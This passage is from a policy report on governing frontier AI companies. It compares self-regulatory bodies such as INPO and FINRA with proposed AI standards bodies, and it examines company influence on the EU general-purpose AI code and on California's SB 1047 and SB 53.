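INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes engineers from other companies, who can recognize a badly run control room. The team watches the staff at work and gives the plant a score from 1 to 5. The score is confidential, but INPO shares it with the other companies' chief executives at a yearly meeting, where a low score is embarrassing. The industry's mutual insurer also sees the scores and can charge a poorly run plant more.

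Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other*, because another meltdown anywhere could have led the public to demand the closure of every plant. Federal law also makes the companies share the cost of a major accident. If the damage exceeds a plant's own insurance of $500 million, all operators must contribute, with a maximum of more than $150 million for each reactor they run. When INPO began, most operators were also regional monopolies. A company in Georgia gained no customers if one in Pennsylvania ran its plant badly, so it had good reason to help.

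Peer pressure still had limits. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In 1987 the public regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut. The company's top executives left only after the shutdown and a damning INPO assessment that followed it.

Unplanned reactor shutdowns fell from several a year per reactor in the early 1980s to fewer than one by the late 1990s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but nobody can say how much, because the NRC tightened its own rules over the same years and operators learned from experience. In 2002, workers at Ohio's Davis-Besse plant, which INPO and the NRC had both been inspecting for years, found that acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor.

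After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a presidential commission recommended that offshore drilling have a safety body similar to the nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. It warned that the American Petroleum Institute shouldn't run the new body, because it was the industry's lobby. The oil companies set up their version, the Center for Offshore Safety, in 2011, but put it inside the American Petroleum Institute. Oil companies compete with each other much more than the nuclear utilities did, and in this respect AI labs are more like the oil companies.

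### Thomas's proposal for a supervised AI body

Thomas, a law student at Harvard, proposed an AI version of FINRA in April 2026. He argues, as the Nonlinear Library's essay does, that competition pushes labs to cut back on safety. A lab that stopped doing this alone would lose ground to its competitors, but a rule that bound all labs would remove that disadvantage.

He adds that officials lack the labs' knowledge, that AI changes faster than statutes can, and that lawsuits come too late for a catastrophe.

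Under Thomas's proposal, Congress would create a new agency and require every developer above certain thresholds for computing power, revenue and research spending to join a self-regulatory body. The obvious candidate is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that included every major frontier lab except xAI when Thomas wrote. Each member would have a seat on the board, and the agency would approve the board's independent directors. Labs would lend staff to the committees that write the audit rules.

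For example, the body might set a threshold on a test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. A lab whose model scored above the threshold would have to run more tests before release. If the lab released the model without running them, the body could suspend the model and fine the lab. If the body did nothing, the agency could go to court.

The argument from competition is the best part of this proposal, because it explains why membership must be compulsory. It doesn't explain why labs should write the rules, since an ordinary statute would also bind them all. Thomas's case for letting labs write them relies on their knowledge and the speed of private rule-making. He criticises a Californian bill on independent verification organisations (private bodies that would certify developers) for giving companies no direct part in setting standards.

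FINRA has more than 3,000 members, while an AI body might have a dozen. Thomas admits that this would concentrate power, but expects a few large labs to be easier to watch than thousands of brokers. Each lab would also have more influence than a FINRA member, because Thomas's plan gives every lab a seat on the board, whereas a FINRA firm has one vote among thousands in an election for a few seats. He hopes that a formal, public process would replace private lobbying, but labs could easily take part in that process and still lobby privately, as brokers do.

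### Hassabis's plan and its rivals

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis published his own proposal for a self-regulatory body, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He writes that AI as capable as a person at every mental task is probably only a few years away. Testing would start as voluntary and later become compulsory, which would give the new body a good deal of influence. It would choose the benchmarks that decide which models count as "frontier", according to Fortune (2026), and its board would include independent technical experts and people from the open-source community. Where national security was at stake, it would test models with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories.

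ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* says frontier labs would be "encouraged" to publish technical details, secure their systems, vet key staff and put enough resources into safety research. SiliconANGLE reports that after release, labs would work with the proposed body to fix critical vulnerabilities. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), the body would also have the larger power to coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew.

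*Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*, by Peers, names Sam Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among the executives who praised the idea. Hassabis would leave the tests to an industry-funded body and make them compulsory only later. But Dario Amodei had asked for a government agency that could block a release from the start. OpenAI preferred to strengthen the government's own testing centre, and Altman had proposed an international forum.

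In September Amodei added a plan that could start without a new regulator. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) describes its three parts: outside evaluators with permanent access to the labs, common safety standards among the labs, and coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments. Elon Musk suggested that competing labs test each other's models before release. His suggestion is close to what INPO does, except that the engineers would be studying a competitor's product.

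### What the Council on Foreign Relations authors would change

Nine days after Hassabis published, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy wrote *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. They accepted that a body like FINRA could work but wanted changes to the design. Nguyen and Tabassi are former chief AI officials of the National Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, respectively.

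Their first condition is to keep standard-setting, testing infrastructure and evaluation separate from the start, each with its own funding. People who define what "safe" and "tested" mean should get no money from AI companies. Companies would instead pay for shared testing equipment and software, perhaps through an engineering group such as MLCommons. This conflicts with Thomas's plan, in which the labs' fees pay for the people who write the rules.

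Nguyen and colleagues also list problems that the plans leave unsolved:

- FINRA's public directors outnumber those from industry, but critics worry that their interests change over time and the board drifts away from the public.
- No inspection of a broker has ever produced a national security secret, while tests of frontier models soon would. A body with early access to every lab's models would be a prime target for spies.
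- Allies in Europe and Asia may not accept a body that American companies pay for, and the public may not trust one that ignores jobs and privacy.
- Labs now decide what outsiders may see, one release at a time and under confidentiality agreements.
- There is no settled science of testing frontier models. Models outgrow benchmarks, and a certificate may be out of date once the developer changes the model.

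The last problem weakens the comparison with finance most. A FINRA inspector can check whether a customer's money is in the account, but an inspector who finds no dangerous behaviour in a model may have run the wrong test.

### The White House order stalls

Bloomberg reported on 17 July that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, for a body like FINRA, developed with help from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. According to Fortune, the SEC would have supervised it. Fortune calls the SEC the only federal agency with explicit statutory power to delegate to such bodies and oversee them, but the Commodity Futures Trading Commission supervises the National Futures Association in much the same way. The SEC would need people who understood AI well enough to reject a bad rule.

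The order never appeared. Anonymous sources told The Information, a technology news site, that a draft had failed to win enough support within the administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's summary of their account on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, links the failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House then reportedly told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did any more.

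If that is accurate, two companies that disliked regulation helped remove the government from the plan, and three that had asked for federal oversight were left to write the standards alone.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body based on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). In The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*, anonymous sources had said that the talks began before Amodei's essay that month.

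Nearly everything else about the plan rests on unnamed sources. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on 24 September that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. Their tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. By 李's account, it would:

- support outside testing of models before release;
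- set standards for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- spell out how labs should carry out promises they had already made voluntarily;
- certify independent auditors.

The working group hadn't decided whether the authority should test models itself. Some members thought the government's testing centre had too few resources and wanted to supplement its tests, but nobody had settled how to divide the work.

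The group had discussed candidates for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser, including Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's former science adviser. Two AI safety researchers, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, were possible scientific advisers. The group had not yet contacted some of the candidates. Christiano is highly qualified, but he sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, so a regulator like FINRA would probably not count him as independent of the industry.

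Membership was also undecided. The first round of assessments would probably exclude Meta and many open-source developers, though the authority could include them later if their models became capable enough. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that no report explains how the authority would enforce its standards.

No confirmed report of a launch had appeared by 25 November 2026. The website Archyde claims that the authority started work in early October, but it gives no source and nothing else supports the claim. The three companies signed the voluntary White House Accord at the end of September, but that is a separate commitment.

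| | FINRA | INPO | Hassabis's plan | Standards Authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must join | By law, every firm that trades securities for the public | Nobody by law, but all American nuclear operators belong | Nobody at first; later, any lab that wants to release a frontier model in the United States | Undecided |
| Who approves the rules | Its board, then the SEC | Its board of industry executives | Its board, working with government | The body itself |
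| Who can punish | FINRA, with appeals to the SEC and the courts | INPO through scores and peer pressure; the NRC can close a plant | Nobody at first; later, a model that fails can't go on sale | Unclear |
| Who pays | Members | Members | Mostly the industry | Not reported, but presumably the labs |

On paper the authority looks more like INPO than FINRA, because it would depend on companies' willingness to join and obey. But it lacks two things that helped INPO. No regulator with the NRC's powers backs it, and labs, unlike utilities, gain from each other's accidents. If one lab's model caused a disaster, its customers could switch to another lab the same day. The disaster might also lead to harsh laws for every lab, so each has some stake in the others' safety. Zuckerberg thinks that labs already have strong reasons of their own to move at a safe pace, but nuclear operators could have said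 roughly the same before Three Mile Island.

### When rivals agree on safety

American antitrust law bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict trade. FINRA is largely safe from it, because Congress set up the system and the SEC approves the rules. Three labs that agreed on rules without government backing would have much less protection.

Companies have used private standards against rivals before. In the best-known example, from 1980, an American fire-safety association was about to approve plastic pipes for electrical wiring. Steel-pipe makers recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which lost by four votes. Plastic pipes may have had real safety problems, but a vote packed with recruits was not a sound way to find out. In 1988 the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against one of the steel companies.

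A professional body's rules can violate antitrust law even when it defends them on safety grounds. The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected that defence.

The legal risk to labs therefore depends on what they agree to do. Warning each other about a new kind of cyberattack is probably safe, and US antitrust authorities have said that companies may share information on cybersecurity. Agreeing on a common test before release is riskier, especially if the test happens to exclude a competitor. A 2004 statute limits the damages against standards bodies that notify the authorities, but it is meant for bodies that are open and balanced, and it doesn't protect the companies that take part. An agreement to delay new models would be the riskiest, because competitors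 would be limiting what they sell.

Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the three companies needed no waiver to talk about safety, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Both may be right, since Amodei wanted labs to slow down together as well as talk. By October the request had apparently grown. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to pursue a coordinated slowdown.

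Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together. He was giving a personal opinion and named no company. His suspicion is reasonable, but it applies less to a waiver that covers only warnings about dangers than to one that lets labs jointly decide when to release products. Congress could avoid the problem by ordering a slowdown itself, because companies that obey a statute have made no agreement with each other. The labs would then need to persuade legislators that a slowdown was necessary.

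### Open models and new companies

Aidan Gomez of Cohere went further than Ferguson and accused the largest labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Thomas thinks the danger to newcomers is small because a frontier model already costs billions of dollars in computing power, and following safety rules adds little to that. This is convincing for a company that wants to build the largest models, but less so for one that finds a way to build a capable model cheaply, since the rules might then be a large share of its costs. Thomas also expects newcomers to object to anticompetitive rules during public comment, before the rules take effect. FINRA's procedure guarantees them that chance, but nothing reported about the Standards Authority shows that its procedure would.

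A lab that runs a model on its own servers can fix a fault after release or switch the model off, but an open-weight developer can do neither once people have downloaded the model's weights. Labs that keep their models on their own servers might assume every developer has this control when they write a standard, and an open-weight model would then fail it however well it had done in testing.

That could be unfair to a competitor, but it could also be right, because nobody can recall a released model that helps someone make a weapon. A fair standard would ask how much harm a model could do once released and demand more testing where a mistake is permanent. Open-weight developers would need to be present when the authority writes the standard, to point out requirements that reflect how the larger labs do business and have little to do with safety. Hassabis would give them a place on the board.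 Leaving them out of the first round of assessments spares them some work, but the three labs would also settle the definitions during that round.

### Whether to start with an imperfect standard

The labs' best reply is that Congress has passed nothing, models are improving quickly, and a flawed standard now may prevent an accident that a perfect one in 2030 would come too late to prevent. Nguyen and colleagues agree that the unanswered questions are no reason to delay. INPO began within a year of the Three Mile Island accident and developed its methods as it went along.

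A private standard risks delaying a better law. Suppose a good statute would halve the number of serious accidents but take two years to pass. A private standard could start today and prevent a fifth of them until the statute replaced it. If the standard had no effect on the statute, it would be worth having. But if legislators felt less urgency because the labs seemed to be managing the problem, the statute might come later. On these invented numbers, the private standard does more harm than good if it delays the statute by more than sixteen months.

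李 reports that someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum thought companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by founding a new organisation, which may not solve the problem.

Early standards can also be hard to remove. In 1975 the SEC began using private credit ratings in its rules on how much capital brokers must hold. Other regulators did the same, and they kept doing so despite several embarrassing failures by the rating agencies. Congress told regulators to stop in 2010, after the financial crisis. Labs that had built their testing around the Standards Authority's first rules would likewise have reason to resist new ones.

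Legislators could lower this risk by making any legal recognition of the authority's standards expire, perhaps after two years. The labs would then have to show what the tests had caught before Congress renewed that recognition. For brokers, 45 years passed between the law that let them regulate themselves and the law that required them all to join a self-regulatory body.

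## The European code that AI companies helped to draft

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI came out in July 2025. Companies took part throughout, but independent experts wrote the code and public authorities approved it. The standards body that three American labs are planning would cover many of the same subjects, including outside testing and incident reports, but it would have no public supervisor.

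### What the law fixes and what it leaves open

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024. Article 53 requires nearly every company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market to document the model and have a copyright policy. Article 55 adds duties for the most capable models, those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model is in this group if it was trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents "without undue delay", and keep the models secure.

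No company can negotiate these duties away. But Article 55 leaves to the code which risks are covered, whether outside testers are required, and how many days count as "undue delay."

Lack of time was one reason for leaving so much open. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that general-purpose AI entered the bill late and that Europe's ordinary standards process was too slow for the Act's timetable. Lobbying may have been another reason. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates corporate influence in Brussels, analysed lobbying records and internal documents from the negotiations. Its report, *Byte by byte* (2023), found that technology companies had disproportionate access to senior officials and largely kept stricter requirements for these models out of the Act.

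A company that signs the code can show that it complies with the Act by following the code. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, this means less paperwork and more legal certainty than proving compliance another way. A company that doesn't sign has the same duties under the Act. Signing doesn't give a company immunity, because following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

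Companies also had little to gain from stalling. If no adequate code had been ready by August 2025, the Act would have let the Commission write common rules itself.

### Thirteen drafters and a thousand participants

The AI Office, the European Commission unit that supervises general-purpose models, chose thirteen chairs and vice-chairs to write the code. The Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists independence, including having no financial interests, among the criteria for selecting them. The drafters included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio; Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament; and Markus Anderljung, who had co-written the paper that advised legislators to begin with broad principles and closely oversee how developers apply them.

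The chairs ran four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and three on safety. An opening consultation drew 427 submissions. The first draft, published in November 2024 with two weeks for comments, drew 354 responses, and the second, published in December, drew 336. After the third draft came out in March 2025, the chairs finished the text in private, missing the 2 May deadline by ten weeks.

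The safety chapters of the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) are full of open questions from the chairs, including what counts as a serious incident, who would be a suitable outside evaluator, and when outside testing might do more harm than good. AI companies could answer such questions from experience and had better opportunities to do so than anyone else.

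The Act treats companies differently from other participants. Article 56(3) lets the AI Office invite model providers to take part in drawing up a code, while civil society, academics and others "may support the process". In practice, providers had separate workshops with the chairs. They had no vote and didn't write the text, so they were formally advisers, though with unusually good access.

### The list of risks

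The first draft would have required signatories to treat six things as systemic risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; the use of AI to automate AI research; large-scale persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale illegal discrimination.

Companies objected most to the last of these. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with the German group LobbyControl, describes confidential papers that Google and Microsoft sent to EU governments. Both companies asked the drafters, in identical words, to make discrimination an optional risk. Civil society groups, by contrast, wrote an open letter to the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, protesting against making measures on fundamental rights, privacy and child sexual abuse material voluntary.

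The third draft moved discrimination to a list of risks "for potential consideration". Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act, including its rapporteur Brando Benifei, wrote to Virkkunen to express "grave concern" about the code, according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025).

The final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) keeps four compulsory risks: weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Automated AI research is no longer a separate risk, but under loss of control the code mentions models that autonomously create or improve other models. Discrimination comes back in a weaker form. A company must draw on examples that include discrimination, privacy and democratic processes when it lists other possible risks, but it then decides whether any of them is systemic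 for its model.

The companies had a legal argument. The Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, and even a fairly weak model can discriminate when it sorts job applications. But a recital, one of the explanatory passages before the Act's articles, mentions harmful bias and discrimination in discussing systemic risks, so the drafters could have defended either choice.

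### Outside evaluators

The first draft called on companies to ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", by the AI Office or others, but didn't define "sufficient".

The final code is much more precise. A company must have qualified outsiders evaluate its model in addition to running its own tests. These evaluators must not depend on the company financially or be under its control. The company must give them adequate access, including, where appropriate, a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Samwald and colleagues say 20 business days is enough for most evaluations. The company can't store or analyse what the evaluators type into the model without their consent.

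There are two exemptions. The first covers a model about as safe as one already on the market, which normally means that it scores no higher on relevant benchmarks and creates no new way for things to go wrong. A model clearly more capable than its predecessors shouldn't qualify.

The second exemption applies if a company looks early for qualified evaluators and finds none. Samwald and colleagues suggest a public call open for 20 business days. With another 20 for the tests, the company would need to start about eight weeks before the planned release. If nobody suitable came forward, it could still release the model, but it would have to count the missing tests as extra uncertainty and justify itself to the AI Office. This exemption could matter a good deal because there are few qualified evaluators.

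Less is public about what each side wanted here. An employee of a non-profit told the Observatory that companies had resisted external evaluation, but that this was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". The clearest request from outside industry came from researchers at RAND, an American research institute. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, asked for evaluations to meet four criteria:

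- internal validity, meaning that the result is correct for the test itself;
- external validity, meaning that the result is a good guide to behaviour outside the test;
- reproducibility, meaning that someone else who repeats the test gets the same result;
- portability, meaning that different organisations can easily run the test on their own systems.

The final code requires the first three. Its definition of reproducibility is almost word for word the same as the one in the RAND paper, but that paper cites an earlier source for it, so the chairs may have taken the wording from either. Similarly, Google and Microsoft's matching sentences could have come from a trade association.

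The missing criterion would have been useful to outsiders, because a regulator that can run a company's test itself doesn't have to rely on the company's account of the result.

### Days to report an incident

The rules on reporting changed even more. Under the first draft, companies would have set up processes for reporting serious incidents and near misses, but with no deadlines. The final code sets four deadlines, three of which match those that legislators had already put in Article 73 of the Act for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that sorts job applicants.

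| What the model contributed to | Deadline in the code | Deadline in Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | No separate deadline |
| A death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days | 15 days, or 2 if a breach of the law is widespread |

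The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved in an incident, much as in Anthropic's later proposal. But Article 73 also counts from awareness, so companies may have had no part in that choice. The Observatory's report, the most detailed account of the lobbying, contains nothing about incident reporting.

The initial report can be incomplete, but the company must update it at least every four weeks and send a final version within 60 days of resolving the incident. Near misses became less important, and a company has to include data on them only when they form a pattern that seems connected to a serious incident.

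Unlike Anthropic's proposed list, the code's five-day category covers cyberattacks even if nobody steals a model's weights or gets hurt. But it might not have covered the break-in at the Australian health-statistics site, because OpenAI's model was an unreleased prototype and the victim was outside the EU.

### Who got into the room

More than 1,000 parties expressed interest in the process, and nearly 400 organisations took part, according to the Observatory. Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outweighed model developers. Other participants did outnumber developers, but the Observatory found that access was much less equal than attendance.

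Fifteen American companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, made up nearly half of the reported list for the provider workshops. The other 350 or so organisations couldn't attend, and sources said they never received the minutes they had been promised. In the larger meetings, participants typed questions in advance and voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. During a meeting, participants could react with emojis but couldn't unmute themselves or write comments.

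Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a human-rights organisation, said the organisers told the groups that only minor changes were still possible.

The Observatory also objected to the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. Wavestone, the lead contractor, had won a Microsoft partner award in 2024, and the big technology companies paid for membership of another contractor, the Centre for European Policy Studies. Sources said the consultants reviewed or summarised written submissions for the drafting. That could affect which points the drafters noticed, since they were unlikely to read hundreds of long submissions with equal care. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties aren't automatically a conflict of interest, though they may be politically problematic.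 Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reports that the two campaign groups took their complaint to the European Ombudswoman in June 2025, claiming that the Commission had failed to respond.

In a further accusation later that month, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had given a few leading American companies privileged access as the text neared completion. Oueslati also co-wrote *Regulating AI Agents*, which repeats the concern, so the two publications aren't independent evidence.

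The Commission and the AI Office hadn't answered the Observatory's questions when it published. On its page, the Commission describes the code as the work of independent experts in a "multi-stakeholder process". The chairs had disclosed the provider workshops, listing them in the third draft beside the surveys and working groups. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, apparently from the chairs of the safety chapter, the writers acknowledge "difficult trade-offs" but call the chapter the best framework of its kind in the world. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain defended the arrangement more moderately, saying it could be seen as a compromise because the Act didn't require the AI Office to include civil society at all.

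### How much companies changed

The Observatory's conclusion that large technology companies weakened the code is most convincing on copyright. Under earlier drafts, companies were to carry out "copyright due diligence" on datasets they got from others. Under the third, they were only to make "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". In their lobbying papers, Google and Microsoft had attacked the stricter wording. The treatment of discrimination also moved closer to what the companies wanted.

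The final code is more demanding than the first draft on outside evaluators and incident reports. That comparison makes the drafting process look better than it should, because the chairs deliberately left the first draft vague. The second draft, which Meta called "regulatory overreach", may have been stricter than the final text in places.

As with the American studies of business comments, a match between a request and a change doesn't prove that one caused the other. Virkkunen had promised that the code would create no "extra burden", and the US vice-president, JD Vance, had warned that European regulation could "kill" AI. Kroet (2025) reports in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that the US Mission to the EU also sent the Commission a letter opposing the code. Under this much pressure, officials might have softened the text even if there had been no provider workshops.

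The code also leaves companies a lot of discretion, which is harder to see by comparing drafts. Each company writes its own criteria for how much systemic risk is acceptable, then decides whether its model meets them. Companies must often use "state-of-the-art" methods, which Samwald and colleagues define as going beyond best practice, but best practice is whatever providers of such models accept as best. If every lab tested poorly for a danger, companies would only be required to improve on those poor tests.

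### Who signed and who refused

A code that companies can refuse to sign gives them a kind of bargaining power that a statute doesn't. Meta's chief lobbyist said the company wouldn't sign without significant changes, and Google also cast doubt on its participation. One civil society representative told the Observatory that the code would be "a joke" if the companies didn't sign, so the drafters would want to give them enough to make them sign.

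Most did sign. In September 2026 the Commission listed 21 companies that had accepted the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral AI. Cohere, whose chief executive has criticised the largest labs, signed too. Gardhouse and colleagues give a total of 24.

Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show in another way that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. The separate chapters were useful because they let xAI object to the copyright rules without rejecting the safety rules.

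Meta refused to sign any part of the code, although it had been on the list for the provider workshops and the chairs had already loosened the copyright chapter. Including a company in the drafting and making concessions therefore doesn't guarantee that it will sign. But the concessions may have helped to persuade Google, which had also hesitated. If drafters weaken a rule to win over two companies, they may get only one signature and lose the protection that the rule gave everyone.

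Meta's refusal did less damage than it would have done to a purely voluntary accord, because Article 55 still binds the company if it offers a model with systemic risk in Europe. The American labs' planned authority would have no such law behind it, so it could not bind a company that refused to join.

The largest Chinese developers are also missing from the Commission's list of signatories. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares the code's rule on outside evaluators with the practice of eight leading developers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (through its parent company) have signed the whole code, and xAI has signed the safety chapter. The other four, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, aren't on the list.

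### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't fine anyone for breaking them until a year later. It can now demand information, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and require a company to reduce a risk. If necessary, it can order a model off the market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a lab with revenue of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million.

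These powers don't include approving models before release. Under the code, a company gives the AI Office its full safety report by the time the model goes on sale. A company acting in good faith can take another 15 business days if it sends an interim report first. The AI Office may therefore start reading about a model when millions of people are already using it.

A company's signature is poor evidence that it complies with the code, but outsiders have little other evidence. Companies send their full reports to the AI Office and have to publish summaries only where these are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can also remove commercially sensitive details from the summaries. An outsider could check whether a summary mentions an independent evaluator, but not whether the evaluator had enough access or whether the company reported an incident on time. The AI Office would have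 to inspect the company's logs and publish its findings before outsiders could know.

Signatories have also set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help apply the code consistently. The taskforce could usefully settle what counts as a "serious" cybersecurity breach. It could also gradually adopt the reading most convenient for its members, as employers at the International Labour Organization have tried to do with the right to strike. Meta gave up this influence when it refused to sign the code.

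### The committee that writes the standards

Companies have a more direct role in Europe's technical standards, which the Act relies on to explain its duties for high-risk systems, such as software used in hiring or education. JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, writes these standards. Once the Commission has accepted a standard, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the duties the standard covers.

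Gardhouse and colleagues describe the committee's membership as "largely drawn from industry". Academics and civil society groups can join, but many lack the money or don't know that they can. In a separate count published in January 2025, the Observatory found that 55% of the committee's 143 members came from companies or consultancies, and about 9% from civil society. The count doesn't show how members voted, and national standards bodies have to approve the final texts. But drafting a standard takes several years, and the people who do it settle many details that nobody else will examine closely.

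The standards were late despite industry's expertise. The Commission requested them in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, but Gardhouse and colleagues, writing in 2026, expected them in the last quarter of that year. The delay was a key reason the EU postponed the high-risk duties, to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Companies thus gained more than a year without those duties because a committee full of their own experts was late, which is a bad incentive even if nobody stalled on purpose.

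The Commission can write "common specifications" if the standards process fails, much as it could have replaced a failed code with its own rules. The code was ten weeks late, but it kept closer to its timetable than the standards did, and the duties it explains took effect on schedule. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* reports that companies had pressed for a delay to the Act and that the Commission refused at the time.

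The code may be temporary. In the first draft, the chairs described it as a bridge until Europe has harmonised standards for general-purpose models. If the Commission gives that work to JTC 21 or a similar committee, companies that could only advise on the code would be able to draft its replacement.

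## Company influence on American AI law

In the United States, companies send letters, lobby officials and occasionally give legislators a finished bill, but legislatures have nothing like the European code's workshops. Comparing drafts is the easiest way to see the companies' influence, although drafts seldom show who made a change.

### California's first attempt

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have needed a written safety plan and the ability to shut a model down completely. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack.

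In July Anthropic told Wiener that it would support the bill if he amended it. It objected to creating a new state regulator and to penalizing companies for poor precautions before any harm had happened. It preferred to hold companies liable after a catastrophe, with the quality of their safety plans counting as evidence of how careful they had been. In August legislators dropped the proposed regulator, narrowed the penalties, and replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take "reasonable care". Amodei then told the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain.

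Those amendments weakened the bill where it mattered most, because a lab can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth.

OpenAI opposed even the amended bill. It argued that the law would drive engineers out of California and that Congress should regulate frontier AI instead. Wiener replied that OpenAI hadn't criticised a single provision in its letter. Meta and Google opposed the bill too, while Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported it. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it covered models based on their size and cost without considering how people used them. Several members of Congress had also urged him to reject it, so the companies' opposition may not fully explain the veto.

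### What SB 53 made compulsory

Wiener returned with SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It is a much lighter law.

| | SB 1047, as legislators passed it | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a dangerous model | Banned if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable | No ban, but large developers must publish how they decide |
| Shutting a model down | Developers had to be able to do it | No such duty |
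| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Reporting a serious incident | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| Largest penalty for a first violation | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training | $1 million |

A July 2025 version of SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits starting in 2030. Legislators removed the requirement before they passed the bill, but the public record doesn't show whose objection persuaded them.

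In its post endorsing SB 53, Anthropic said the bill would formalise practices that it and many other frontier labs already followed. This was mostly true, since the leading labs already published safety frameworks and reports on new models. But the bill also added duties, including protecting whistleblowers and sending the state regular summaries of the risks from models that a company used only internally.

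SB 53 specifies which subjects a large developer's framework must cover but sets almost no minimum standards for what the developer does about them. If a lab's policy is to release a model after one weak test, the law requires the lab to publish that policy and run the test. The lab can also loosen the policy later, provided it publishes the change and the reasons for it within 30 days. The law still gives the public more than voluntary practice did, because a lab can no longer quietly ignore its own framework when a competitor gets ahead.

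In August 2025, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a company as meeting California's requirements if it had signed the European code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final law contains a much narrower version: state officials can let developers meet the incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal standard.

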